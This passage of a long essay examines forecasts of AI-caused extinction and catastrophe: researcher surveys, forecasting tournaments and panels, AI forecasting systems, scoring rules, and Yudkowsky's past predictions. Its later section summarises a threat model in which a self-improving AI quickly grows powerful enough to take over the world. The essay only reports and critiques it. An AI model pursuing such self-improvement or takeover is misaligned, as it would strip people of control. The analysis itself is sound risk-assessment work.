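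The extinction answers look steadier, with every median at either 5% or 10%, but they aren't quite consistent. The unrestricted question covers everything in the two restricted versions, so it should get at least as high a probability as either. Instead its median was 5%, while one of the restricted versions had a median of 10%. AI Impacts argues that if researchers put the narrower risk at 5% or more, they must put the general risk at 5% or more. By the same reasoning, the 10% answer implies a general risk of at least 10%. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the mismatch suggests that a gap between 5% and 10% in these surveys means very little.

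All of these questions asked for a percentage. Members of the public gave far higher estimates of extinction risk in that format than in a "1 in X" format that included examples of rare events. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results. A researcher whose real guess was one in a million would surely type 0 or 1 rather than 5, and it is hard to explain all the answers of 10% or 50% as failed attempts to write a tiny number. Researchers who had thought hard about the subject also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest.

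The last point is the most persuasive. The argument about typing 0 or 1 assumes people have a real guess before they read the question, and many may not. Someone who thinks "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" might type 5% for the same reason titotal's Ed gave 5% to a volcanic eruption he knew nothing about.

### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied. AI Impacts considers this rate typical or even high for a survey of this kind. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, with rates nearer 10% expected for very large mailing lists. It also cites another recent survey of AI researchers, which had a 4% response rate.

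A survey with a normal response rate can still give a misleading result. Suppose 15% of the people invited reply, and 60% of them put the risk at 5% or more, but only 45% of those who didn't reply would have done so. Across the whole group the share would be 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 45%, or about 47%, so the true median would be below 5%.

AI Impacts has some good evidence against a large bias from worried people being more likely to respond. Its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people had no reason to expect questions about extinction. Of those who began answering, 95% reached the end. Among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate was still 5%.

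But if, as this defence holds, people who have barely considered the question give the same median as the whole group, their 5% owes little to expertise. A researcher may know how to train an image classifier without any special insight into whether governments would lose control of a much more capable system.

The remaining biases that AI Impacts could measure skew the results in different directions. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average researcher and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to take part, but were more worried about extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys like this may also overrepresent people who are optimistic about what AI can do. Someone who thinks the technology has no future is less likely to have made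 a career of it, so a higher response rate would not fix this bias.

The choice of group can matter much more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend an event about extinction are likely to be worried about it already. But the organisers also changed the wording slightly, offered fixed bands instead of a blank box, and asked more than two years later, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

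AI Impacts sees little reason to think its survey figures are highly reliable as forecasts, but says they disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. The survey does show that some are worried, and it is good evidence about what AI researchers think, but it is much weaker evidence about what AI will do.

### A tournament of persuasion

Unlike a survey, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was meant to give people a chance to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up its findings on AI with the institute, 169 people took part, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI or on other threats such as nuclear war and pandemics.

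The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage they read the arguments of another team. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that helped others forecast more accurately.

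Because no one can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the institute used "reciprocal scoring" for questions like that, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This is meant to encourage careful thought, since people who expect the others to think carefully do best by thinking carefully too. However, forecasters who share a mistake can all score well.

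After four months of argument, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at about 3%. The two groups' estimates had barely converged.

The superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously. They put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2.13%, compared with 4% for nuclear weapons, but they thought AI was about ten times more likely than nuclear weapons to kill everyone. Both groups ranked AI as a priority for extra money and effort. Individual forecasts could also be far from the median. One superforecaster began the tournament with a 21.9% chance of extinction from AI by 2030, while the group's median for that date was one in a million.

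### Why nobody changed their mind

Two people who trust each other's honesty and competence should both become less sure when they disagree this much. Why did the disagreement make so little difference?

Perhaps the participants didn't argue for long enough. The tournament covered many risks besides AI, and some of them may never have heard the other side's best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute later tested this by bringing together 22 worried and sceptical forecasters for a study of AI alone. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes that study.

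The superforecasters may not have known enough about AI, and a forecast from a group called Samotsvety offers some support for this. In 2022, 13 of its forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. According to Samotsvety (2022), most of them had at least read Carlsmith's report, which they discussed over several weekly meetings, and about five had some expertise in AI. A few were also superforecasters. But a takeover needn't kill everyone, so their figure should be higher than one for extinction. And the 21 superforecasters who later worked through Carlsmith's six steps arrived at 1%, so familiarity with his argument doesn't reliably lead people to 25%.

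The experts may instead be biased, if they chose the field because they already found the arguments for catastrophe convincing. A tournament can't correct for this, because it draws its experts from those already in the field. Superforecasters are chosen for their past accuracy, which is a better qualification than concern about the risk, but they demonstrated it on questions about the next few months or years. When the institute checked the XPT forecasts that had resolved by 2025, neither group had been clearly more accurate.

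The groups also expected different things from the technology. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. AGI here meant AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, or to change the world as much as that would. When they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100, from 0.38% to more than 1.5%. This closes part of the gap with the experts' 3%, but much of it remains.

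The 0.38% looks out of date by the superforecasters' own reasoning, because those in the XPT thought powerful AI was probably a very long way off. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel of superforecasters about AGI, using a stricter definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and that the panel expected it around 2047 if it happened.

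The remaining disagreement may come from how people think the world works. Karger, the institute's research director, discusses "cruxes and different worldviews" in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. People who start from history see a species that has survived everything so far and adapts when things go wrong, so they want very strong evidence before forecasting its end. Others start from the technology and see a new kind of agent that could outthink people, and they want to know why that should go well. The two groups can agree on every fact about current AI and still disagree about which side has the burden of proof.

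The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also tended to give the lowest estimates of AI risk. This supports the low estimates if skill at judging other forecasters is correlated with skill at judging AI, but nobody has shown that it is.

### A panel that reports every month

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions about once a month and is due to run until 2028. The panel started with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy.

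The first three rounds showed little sign that economists were more sceptical about AI progress than people from AI companies. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of professional groups on questions about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. The balance of professions on the panel therefore seems to matter little, at least for forecasts of progress.

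LEAP has an advantage over a one-off survey because the answers to many of its questions can be checked soon after they are given. In spring 2026, for example, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year.

In its round on catastrophe, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. It asked for separate answers for two scenarios for 2030: a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

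In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 5% and 10% if progress is rapid. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100, so AI accounted for most of the estimated risk.

The panel was far more confident that AI would do some serious harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. Much of the argument is therefore about what happens between a bad accident and a global disaster. Some panellists expected early disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters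 who reviewed Carlsmith's steps had hoped for something similar.

### Votes mistaken for probabilities

Combining these answers into one overall estimate requires knowing how likely each scenario is. LEAP's first round seemed to provide those probabilities, but the question was flawed.

The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for reality. In November 2025 it reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

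A critic objected that there were only three scenarios and that even the slow one was ambitious. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some homes had robots that could make coffee. Respondents who expected less progress had no way to say so. One of the report's authors replied that the wording "best match" allowed for slower progress, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

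Events have since weakened the objection, at least for software. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person about three hours. But the labels could still have influenced people. A panellist who reads that a world with coffee-making robots counts as "slow" may decide their own expectations are too low.

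The other objection was more serious. The 23% was a predicted share of votes, not a probability, so it mixed panellists' beliefs about AI with their beliefs about how the panel would vote. Suppose one panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid. She answers 23%, although she thinks rapid progress has no chance. Another panellist thinks there is a 60% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone would call it rapid, and otherwise expects no one to. He could reasonably answer 100%, the most likely share, or 60%, the average share.

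The same author at first defended calling the results probabilities, as long as the report made clear that they concerned the best match. The critic and titotal kept objecting, and within about three weeks of the criticism the institute had changed both the report and its public summary. In both, it now writes that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected a headline result in public after outsiders found the mistake, which is a good example of the habit the rationalist community recommends. But nobody had asked the experts for probabilities, so the correction couldn't supply them.

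The panel's answers give one estimate of the risk of catastrophe under slow progress and another under rapid progress, and readers have to judge for themselves which to expect. There is no sound basis for combining the estimates into an overall figure, because the 23% and 28% are not probabilities. If they were, and if the risk under moderate progress fell between the other two, the expert figures would imply a risk of roughly 4% to 8% by 2100.

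In spring 2026, the institute improved its question by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. A percentage has a clear meaning here because a majority either agrees or doesn't. The answer is still a forecast of the panel's opinion, but it can no longer be confused with the share of panelists who would agree.

### Asking the machines

The AI forecasters mentioned earlier belong to a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO). Harford explains that they estimate the chances of AI causing disasters of increasing severity, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. They also estimate an 8.5% chance that a catastrophe from any cause will kill that tenth by 2050.

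The top rung is close to the event whose probability forecasters estimated in the XPT and LEAP, so these figures, unlike most, can be compared.

| Chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity or more | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
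| AIRO's AI systems, 2026 | below 0.5% | below 5% | |

Superforecasters in 2022 gave almost the same figure for 2100 as experts in 2026 gave for a world of slow progress. This fits the idea that much of the XPT disagreement was about how soon powerful AI would arrive. AIRO's figures are compatible with either LEAP scenario by 2050, but are lower than the rapid scenario's figures by 2030.

The case for listening to AI forecasters rests on their results in other areas. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and records of armed conflict. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system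 from the company Cassi AI had ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions. In early results on the data questions, seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters, but machines have an obvious advantage there because they can look up many figures quickly.

Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The test found no statistically significant difference between its overall accuracy and that of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how well they would have done on newer questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

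Even if AI systems now forecast as well as superforecasters, their estimates of extinction risk deserve only as much trust as superforecasters' estimates do, and nobody has tested superforecasters on events that may be decades away. A system joins ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after submission, so a newcomer's score depends on questions that resolve quickly. Skill at predicting next month's share prices is some evidence of good judgement, but that task is very different from forecasting events in 2050.

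AI forecasters have some advantages over human ones, since they have no careers in AI safety to protect and did not take up the subject out of fear. But they are trained on human writing, which includes many arguments about AI risk and may well include the surveys and tournaments above. If AIRO's figures resemble LEAP's, the match may be independent support for the human estimates, or the models may be repeating what was in their training data. The training their developers give them may also affect how they discuss the dangers of AI.

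AIRO's ladder is its most useful feature, because people will be able to check the lower rungs. If AI systems predict thousand-death accidents well, that will be a reason to take them more seriously. It won't show that they are right about the top rung because, as titotal argued about terrorism, a pattern among small disasters may not continue to very large ones. The causes may also differ. The LEAP forecasters most often expected an early AI disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and a system could forecast both very well but still be unable to predict whether an AI would try to take over.

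## How forecasts are scored, and what scoring can say about extinction

Meteorologists were scoring probability forecasts long before anyone estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe. The two most familiar scoring rules date from the early 1950s, and *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) credits them to Brier and Good. A lower score is better under both rules.

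The Brier score for n yes-or-no questions is

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25.

The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. It differs from the Brier score most on confident mistakes. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier score is 0.98, and if they gave it 0.1%, the score is only slightly worse, at 0.998. The logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who gave it 0% gets an infinite logarithmic score, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterwards.

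Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters can't expect to do better by stating anything other than their real beliefs, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains for the Brier score. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely gets her best expected score, 0.21, by saying 70%. She expects 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.30 if she says 100%. Prizes can give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. *Who Predicted 2022* quotes a contestant who exaggerated his probabilities on purpose because he cared only about his chance of finishing near the top.

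### Being calibrated and being useful

Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. Ann gives rain a 50% chance every day. Ben says 80% on five of the days, and it rains on four of them. He says 20% on the other five, and it rains on one. Cara says 99% on the days Ben says 80%, and 1% on the days he says 20%.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
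| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Cara | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.196 | 0.93 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Ben is just as well calibrated and can also tell days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely, which statisticians call resolution. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) expresses the Brier score as the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a term for how unpredictable the events are. That last term depends only on how often it rains, and here it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

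Cara is as good as Ben at picking out wet days, but she is much too confident. She does better than Ann on the Brier score and worse on the logarithmic score, so which of them is the better forecaster depends on how heavily one penalizes confident mistakes.

Calibration gets most of the attention in the rationalist community, perhaps because people can check their own with a spreadsheet. But Mowshowitz, who reviews another blogger's predictions every year, calls it "a small part of making good predictions" in *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions*.

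### How many questions it takes

One forecast can't show whether someone is calibrated. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, that is the usual result when 10% is the right forecast, and also when 5% or 1% is.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a long series of unrelated events, and a critic thinks 5% would have been right. After 20 events, the forecaster expects about two to have happened and the critic expects one. The chance that none will have happened is 12% if the forecaster is right and 36% if the critic is, so even that result would favour the critic by only three to one. After 100 events, they expect ten and five, but either count could easily be off by two or three. Determining which of them is right, with a one-in-twenty chance of error in each direction, takes roughly 300 events, or 150 to 200 if a less reliable answer is acceptable.

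The events have to be unrelated because a single surprise could otherwise decide many of them at once. Three hundred people's forecasts of human extinction would all be about the same event.

### What survival would show

Suppose a worried forecaster gives extinction by 2035 a 10% chance, a sceptic gives it 0.5%, and we find them equally credible. If humanity is still here in 2035, the sceptic will have given that outcome 99.5% and the worried forecaster 90%. The odds in the sceptic's favour then rise from 1:1 to 0.995:0.90, which raises our confidence in the sceptic from 50% to about 52.5%. The table shows how this result changes when the worried forecaster gives extinction a higher probability.

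| Worried forecast of extinction by 2035 | Odds in the sceptic's favour after survival | Confidence in the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 90% | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 99% | 100 to 1 | 99% |

If humanity survives the next decade, that will count heavily against a 99% forecast of extinction. It will barely count against Hubinger's and Hinton's figures of around 10%, but it will count more against Soares's, which was above 50%.

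Waiting longer does little to settle a disagreement about low yearly risks. If the worried forecaster says 1% a year and the sceptic says 0.05%, humanity would have to survive more than 300 years before the odds favoured the sceptic by 20 to 1. Higher yearly figures are easier to test. If the forecaster says 10% a year and the sceptic says 0.1%, the odds would reach 20 to 1 within thirty years.

Survival to 2035 would do little to vindicate the sceptic. It would favour a forecaster who put the risk of extinction at one in a million over one who said 0.5% by only 1.005 to 1. A worried forecaster who said 10% would still earn a Brier score of 0.01, which would be excellent in any tournament.

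The calculation counts survival as evidence, even though only survivors can ever check the forecast. Anyone who rejects survival as evidence cannot count it against a forecaster who said 99% either. The calculation also assumes that the forecast was unconditional. Yudkowsky's was conditional on someone building superintelligence, so if nobody has done so by 2035, survival will not be evidence for or against it.

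The same problem has come up with nuclear war. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports forecasts that 34 people made in 1997 of the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next ten years, specialists in nuclear proliferation put the chance at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. Everyone had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so a specialist with 3% in mind was supposed to say zero. There was no nuclear war, and the specialists scored better. Tetlock's team then rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had happened before 2007. In that case the specialists did worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

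People who dismiss a disaster will have a better record than those who warn of it until it happens, whether or not they judged the risk correctly. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for cataclysms because it penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then occurs. This is good advice for disasters that some people survive, but after extinction nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

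### Scoring something else instead

Researchers can score forecasts of smaller disasters, such as those on AIRO's ladder, and hope that the results also apply to forecasts of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists some XPT questions on other dangers that will resolve in 2030. One is about the number of international health emergencies that kill at least 10,000 people. Superforecasters and experts both expected about two.

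Small disasters are a useful proxy for large ones only if the two are alike. They could also mislead, because if early accidents frighten governments into acting, as some LEAP panellists expect, a run of small disasters could make a large one less likely. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive".

Critics can also check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other before the outcome is known. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over five years implies a 41% chance over twenty-five. In Tetlock's study, most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years gave probabilities for the longer periods that were too low for this formula. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula and also made more accurate forecasts on their subject. But consistent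 forecasts can still be wrong, and forecasters need not assume that the risk from AI is the same every year.

The boldest substitute is reciprocal scoring, the XPT's method of rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. An answer of zero takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick search and 500 million takes serious modelling.

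The forecasters could all win by saying zero. But suppose one of them always does the serious work, the others know that somebody does, and everyone expects serious work to lead to the same number. Then the others can win only by doing the work too.

Forecasters must therefore trust one another to make an effort, avoid colluding, and expect the others to have roughly the same information. Someone who has read an obscure article has a reason to ignore it if the other team has probably missed it. Karger's team suggests using large teams to address this. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

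The team tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast such things as COVID cases, the weather and oil prices a few weeks ahead. Some competed for prizes for getting closest to the truth, and others for getting closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew that its prizes would be given out at random. People who aimed to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as those who aimed at the truth, and both groups did better than the control group. On a secondary measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecasts, those who aimed at the truth did slightly better.

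This is decent evidence that the method gets people to try. But careful people who look up the same oil price will give roughly the same answer, whereas careful people in the XPT did not agree about extinction. Someone who privately believes the risk is 20%, and knows that the organisers will compare her answer with the XPT superforecasters', will score best by writing something close to their 0.38%, so her score will measure how well she knows their opinion.

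Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to share a bias, so there is no benefit in allowing for one. This argument is only as reassuring as those records, which come from ordinary questions.

### The community's record on ordinary questions

LessWrong has surveyed its readers on and off since 2009. In one survey, 1,141 people answered ten general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is densest, and stated how sure they were of each answer. They were mildly overconfident, expecting to get 4.79 right on average and getting 4.40. When they were ten percentage points more confident in an answer, it was about nine points more likely to be correct.

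Calibration looks much worse when the questions are examined one by one. Respondents gave an average chance of 22% that they had correctly named the best-selling video game, but only 7% had. They were underconfident on a question about a Norse god, giving an average of 75% when 87% were right. A commenter on *2012 survey results* had already explained that a single question provides so little evidence about calibration, however many people answer it, because everyone will seem overconfident if the question is harder than it looks.

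People with closer ties to the community did slightly better. The 91 who had attended a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches these habits, expected 0.15 more correct answers than they got, compared with 0.39 for the whole group. The workshops may have helped, or they may attract people who were already careful. The marking was lenient on misspelt answers, and stricter marking would have raised the overall gap to 0.54.

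The community's best-known record of forecasting, as opposed to general knowledge, belongs to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He makes about a hundred predictions a year, on subjects ranging from elections to his friends' relationships, and then grades them publicly. The table combines his results from *2020 Predictions* and *Grading My 2021 Predictions* (2022).

| Stated confidence | Right in 2020 | Right in 2021 | Both years |
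|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 of 16 | 11 of 22 | 50% |
| 70% | 15 of 21 | 20 of 26 | 74% |
| 80% | 14 of 22 | 20 of 23 | 76% |
| 90% | 16 of 19 | 10 of 11 | 87% |

This is a good record, though he chose the questions himself and many were about his own plans. A political columnist who tried the same exercise in *Predictions are hard* was right on half of his 90% predictions and 29% of his 70% ones.

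Alexander was about ten points overconfident in 2020. He traced most of the misses to two mistakes, one of which was expecting COVID lockdowns to end much sooner than they did. But he wondered whether the result was so bad, because if most years are normal and a few are very strange, a forecaster who is well calibrated in the long run should look slightly underconfident in the normal years and badly overconfident in the strange ones. He is right, and this is a problem for anyone with a good record from normal years, because that record may not include the kind of year that a forecast of catastrophe is about.

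Forecasters in a contest can't choose which questions they are scored on. In the contest that Alexander describes in *Who Predicted 2023* (2024), about 3,300 of his readers gave probabilities for the same fifty events. Alexander placed in the 88th percentile, and the median superforecaster in the 70th. Five of the previous year's top fifteen entered again and averaged the 88th percentile, so their earlier success had come from both skill and luck. Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of thousands of users, would have placed in the 99.5th.

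Metaculus has looked weaker on AI. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* put the Brier score of its community forecasts at 0.126 on all subjects and 0.237 on AI, close to the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. (A reader later found the overall score listed as 0.092 for what should have been much the same questions.) Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred, all Metaculus staff, replied that the AI figure covered only some of the AI questions and that the score on all 64 was 0.207.

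They also pointed out that a mediocre score can come from hard questions. A forecaster who correctly gave each event a 29% chance would average about 0.206. When they simulated the 64 questions assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The community may therefore be well calibrated on AI, but 64 questions are too few to establish it.

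### From next month to next century

Most of these questions resolved within a year. Evidence about longer forecasts is scarce, partly because old predictions are hard to check. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that predictions made decades ahead were often too vague to score, and that the information needed to check a precise one may no longer exist. On Metaculus, the community's average Brier score was 0.112 a month before questions resolved and 0.145 a year before, but only eight questions had forecasts made five years ahead.

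Tetlock's study is unusual because it covers up to twenty-five years. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and other well-informed people which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. Accuracy fell as the period grew longer, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Proliferation specialists beat the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057, but specialists on borders did no better than anyone else.

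The proliferation specialists' advantage was nearly all in resolution. Both groups were well calibrated, but the specialists were better at telling which countries would get nuclear weapons. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts of events decades ahead, at least on some subjects.

The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also tried to give forecasters a fair chance by choosing slow changes with known causes. They excluded anything with less than a 5% rate of change over twenty-five years, and extinction would not have qualified. A forecaster can study how Pakistan got the bomb before predicting what Iran will do, but has no earlier human extinction to study.

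A better short-run record also did not help to settle the longer-run questions about nuclear war. The specialists had given lower figures than the others for ten and twenty-five years, but the two groups almost agreed on fifty years (29% and 30%) and a hundred (40% and 42%). In the XPT, too, accuracy on the early questions was little help in deciding whose view of extinction to trust.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, with checks on data centres. His movement is spending heavily to bring about such a treaty. The systems gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at, and admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject their answer the first time it challenged his worldview. His reason may be sound. But if it justifies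 discounting superforecasters' low estimates of extinction, it also weakens the case for trusting a community member's estimate of 50% because of the community's good record with elections and lockdowns.

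## Past predictions of catastrophe and what became of them

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction while it is pending, but Yudkowsky has been predicting technological catastrophe since the 1990s, and some of his early predictions can now be checked. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, collected several of them in June 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). He wrote most of the post after Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated human extinction from AI as virtually certain.

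Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's risk estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject, a narrower claim than his critics sometimes suggest. He still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent, and called even that extremely high.

### The nanotechnology war

Yudkowsky's first forecast of catastrophe was about nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things atom by atom. In an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty, he guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010" and called deliberate misuse a "virtual certainty". In *Re: Major Technologies*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that the "most probable kill" was grey goo (tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything) or a nuclear war provoked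 by nanotechnology.

In another message that year, reproduced in the satirical post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less", and his most realistic estimate for a nanotechnological war was before 2015. The post restates this as a 70% chance of extinction from nanotechnology, which is stronger than what he wrote. He set no deadline for the 30% and didn't attribute the remaining risk to any one technology.

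His solution was to build an AI smarter than people before anyone built the weapons. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set a target of 2010, with 2005 "being preferable". Garfinkel understands this race to be a large part of why Yudkowsky helped found the institute that became MIRI. Yudkowsky was more guarded about dates in the plan than in the messages. He described 2010 as the probable deadline for getting there first, rather than the most likely date for success, and wrote that both technologies might well develop more slowly.

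No such machines had arrived by 2010 or 2015, and there was no nanotechnological war. If we read the 30% as his probability that humanity would reach 2020, its survival favours someone who expected no catastrophe over him by a little over three to one, which is modest evidence. The absence of the technology is more damaging, because he had given a checkable date for it. His claim that people would use nanotechnology to destroy the world once they had it remains untested.

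### The AI due in 2008

In October 2000, Yudkowsky's institute predicted on its website that its own AI would become smarter than people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It called this "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding.

The institute never built such an AI. It had planned to use a new programming language called Flare, which, according to the documentation, would solve problems nobody could realistically solve in any other language. Garfinkel doubts that any of this technical work has helped later AI research much. He admitted that he hadn't properly read some of the main documents, which makes him a weak judge of their quality, but the project's failure is clear without reading them.

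In January 2000, Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, and he wanted to start an entire AI industry. By April 2001 he had added a note saying that a private research team might manage it after all. He was still optimistic about small teams in 2005, when he wrote that a newer theory of his might let the project "get by with fewer people", as long as they were brilliant. His original plan was closer to the truth, but even that plan denied that intelligence was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", which is a fair description of how companies later built large language models.

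### A brain in a box

Yudkowsky's faith in small teams also shaped his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would overtake people. He pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". A few programmers would discover some deep insights and write an AI clever enough to improve its own code. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next one, and it would soon be powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", roughly data.

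Garfinkel picks out four reasons Yudkowsky gave. The human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, so the instructions for building a mind must be fairly short. The brain doesn't look very complicated next to a computer operating system. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but do no science, so a small change in design can make an enormous difference. And natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind.

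These reasons make it plausible that a short program could be very intelligent, but they don't show that it could run on a cheap computer. Garfinkel makes this point about the genome, arguing that a human-level system might need fewer than ten million lines of code and that computing power could still be the main obstacle to building it.

Garfinkel's post says Yudkowsky treated it as at least plausible that the economy would grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But the number came from Hanson, and a footnote to the post quotes Yudkowsky's reply that it "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, once the AI has nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected the AI to take some years to reach a critical point before that. Garfinkel considers the prediction very extreme even at ten orders of magnitude, a ten-billion-fold increase.

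Companies with huge amounts of data and computing power built today's leading AI systems, so Hanson has been closer to right on that question. But he also praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense through hand-written facts and rules, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end. Garfinkel finds some of Yudkowsky's other views in the debate more reasonable than Hanson's, and Yudkowsky maintains that he did better overall. Nobody knows yet whether an AI will improve itself very suddenly. If one does, Yudkowsky will have been right about the speed, though it will probably happen in a data centre and not in a basement as he imagined.

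### Confidence in the early arguments

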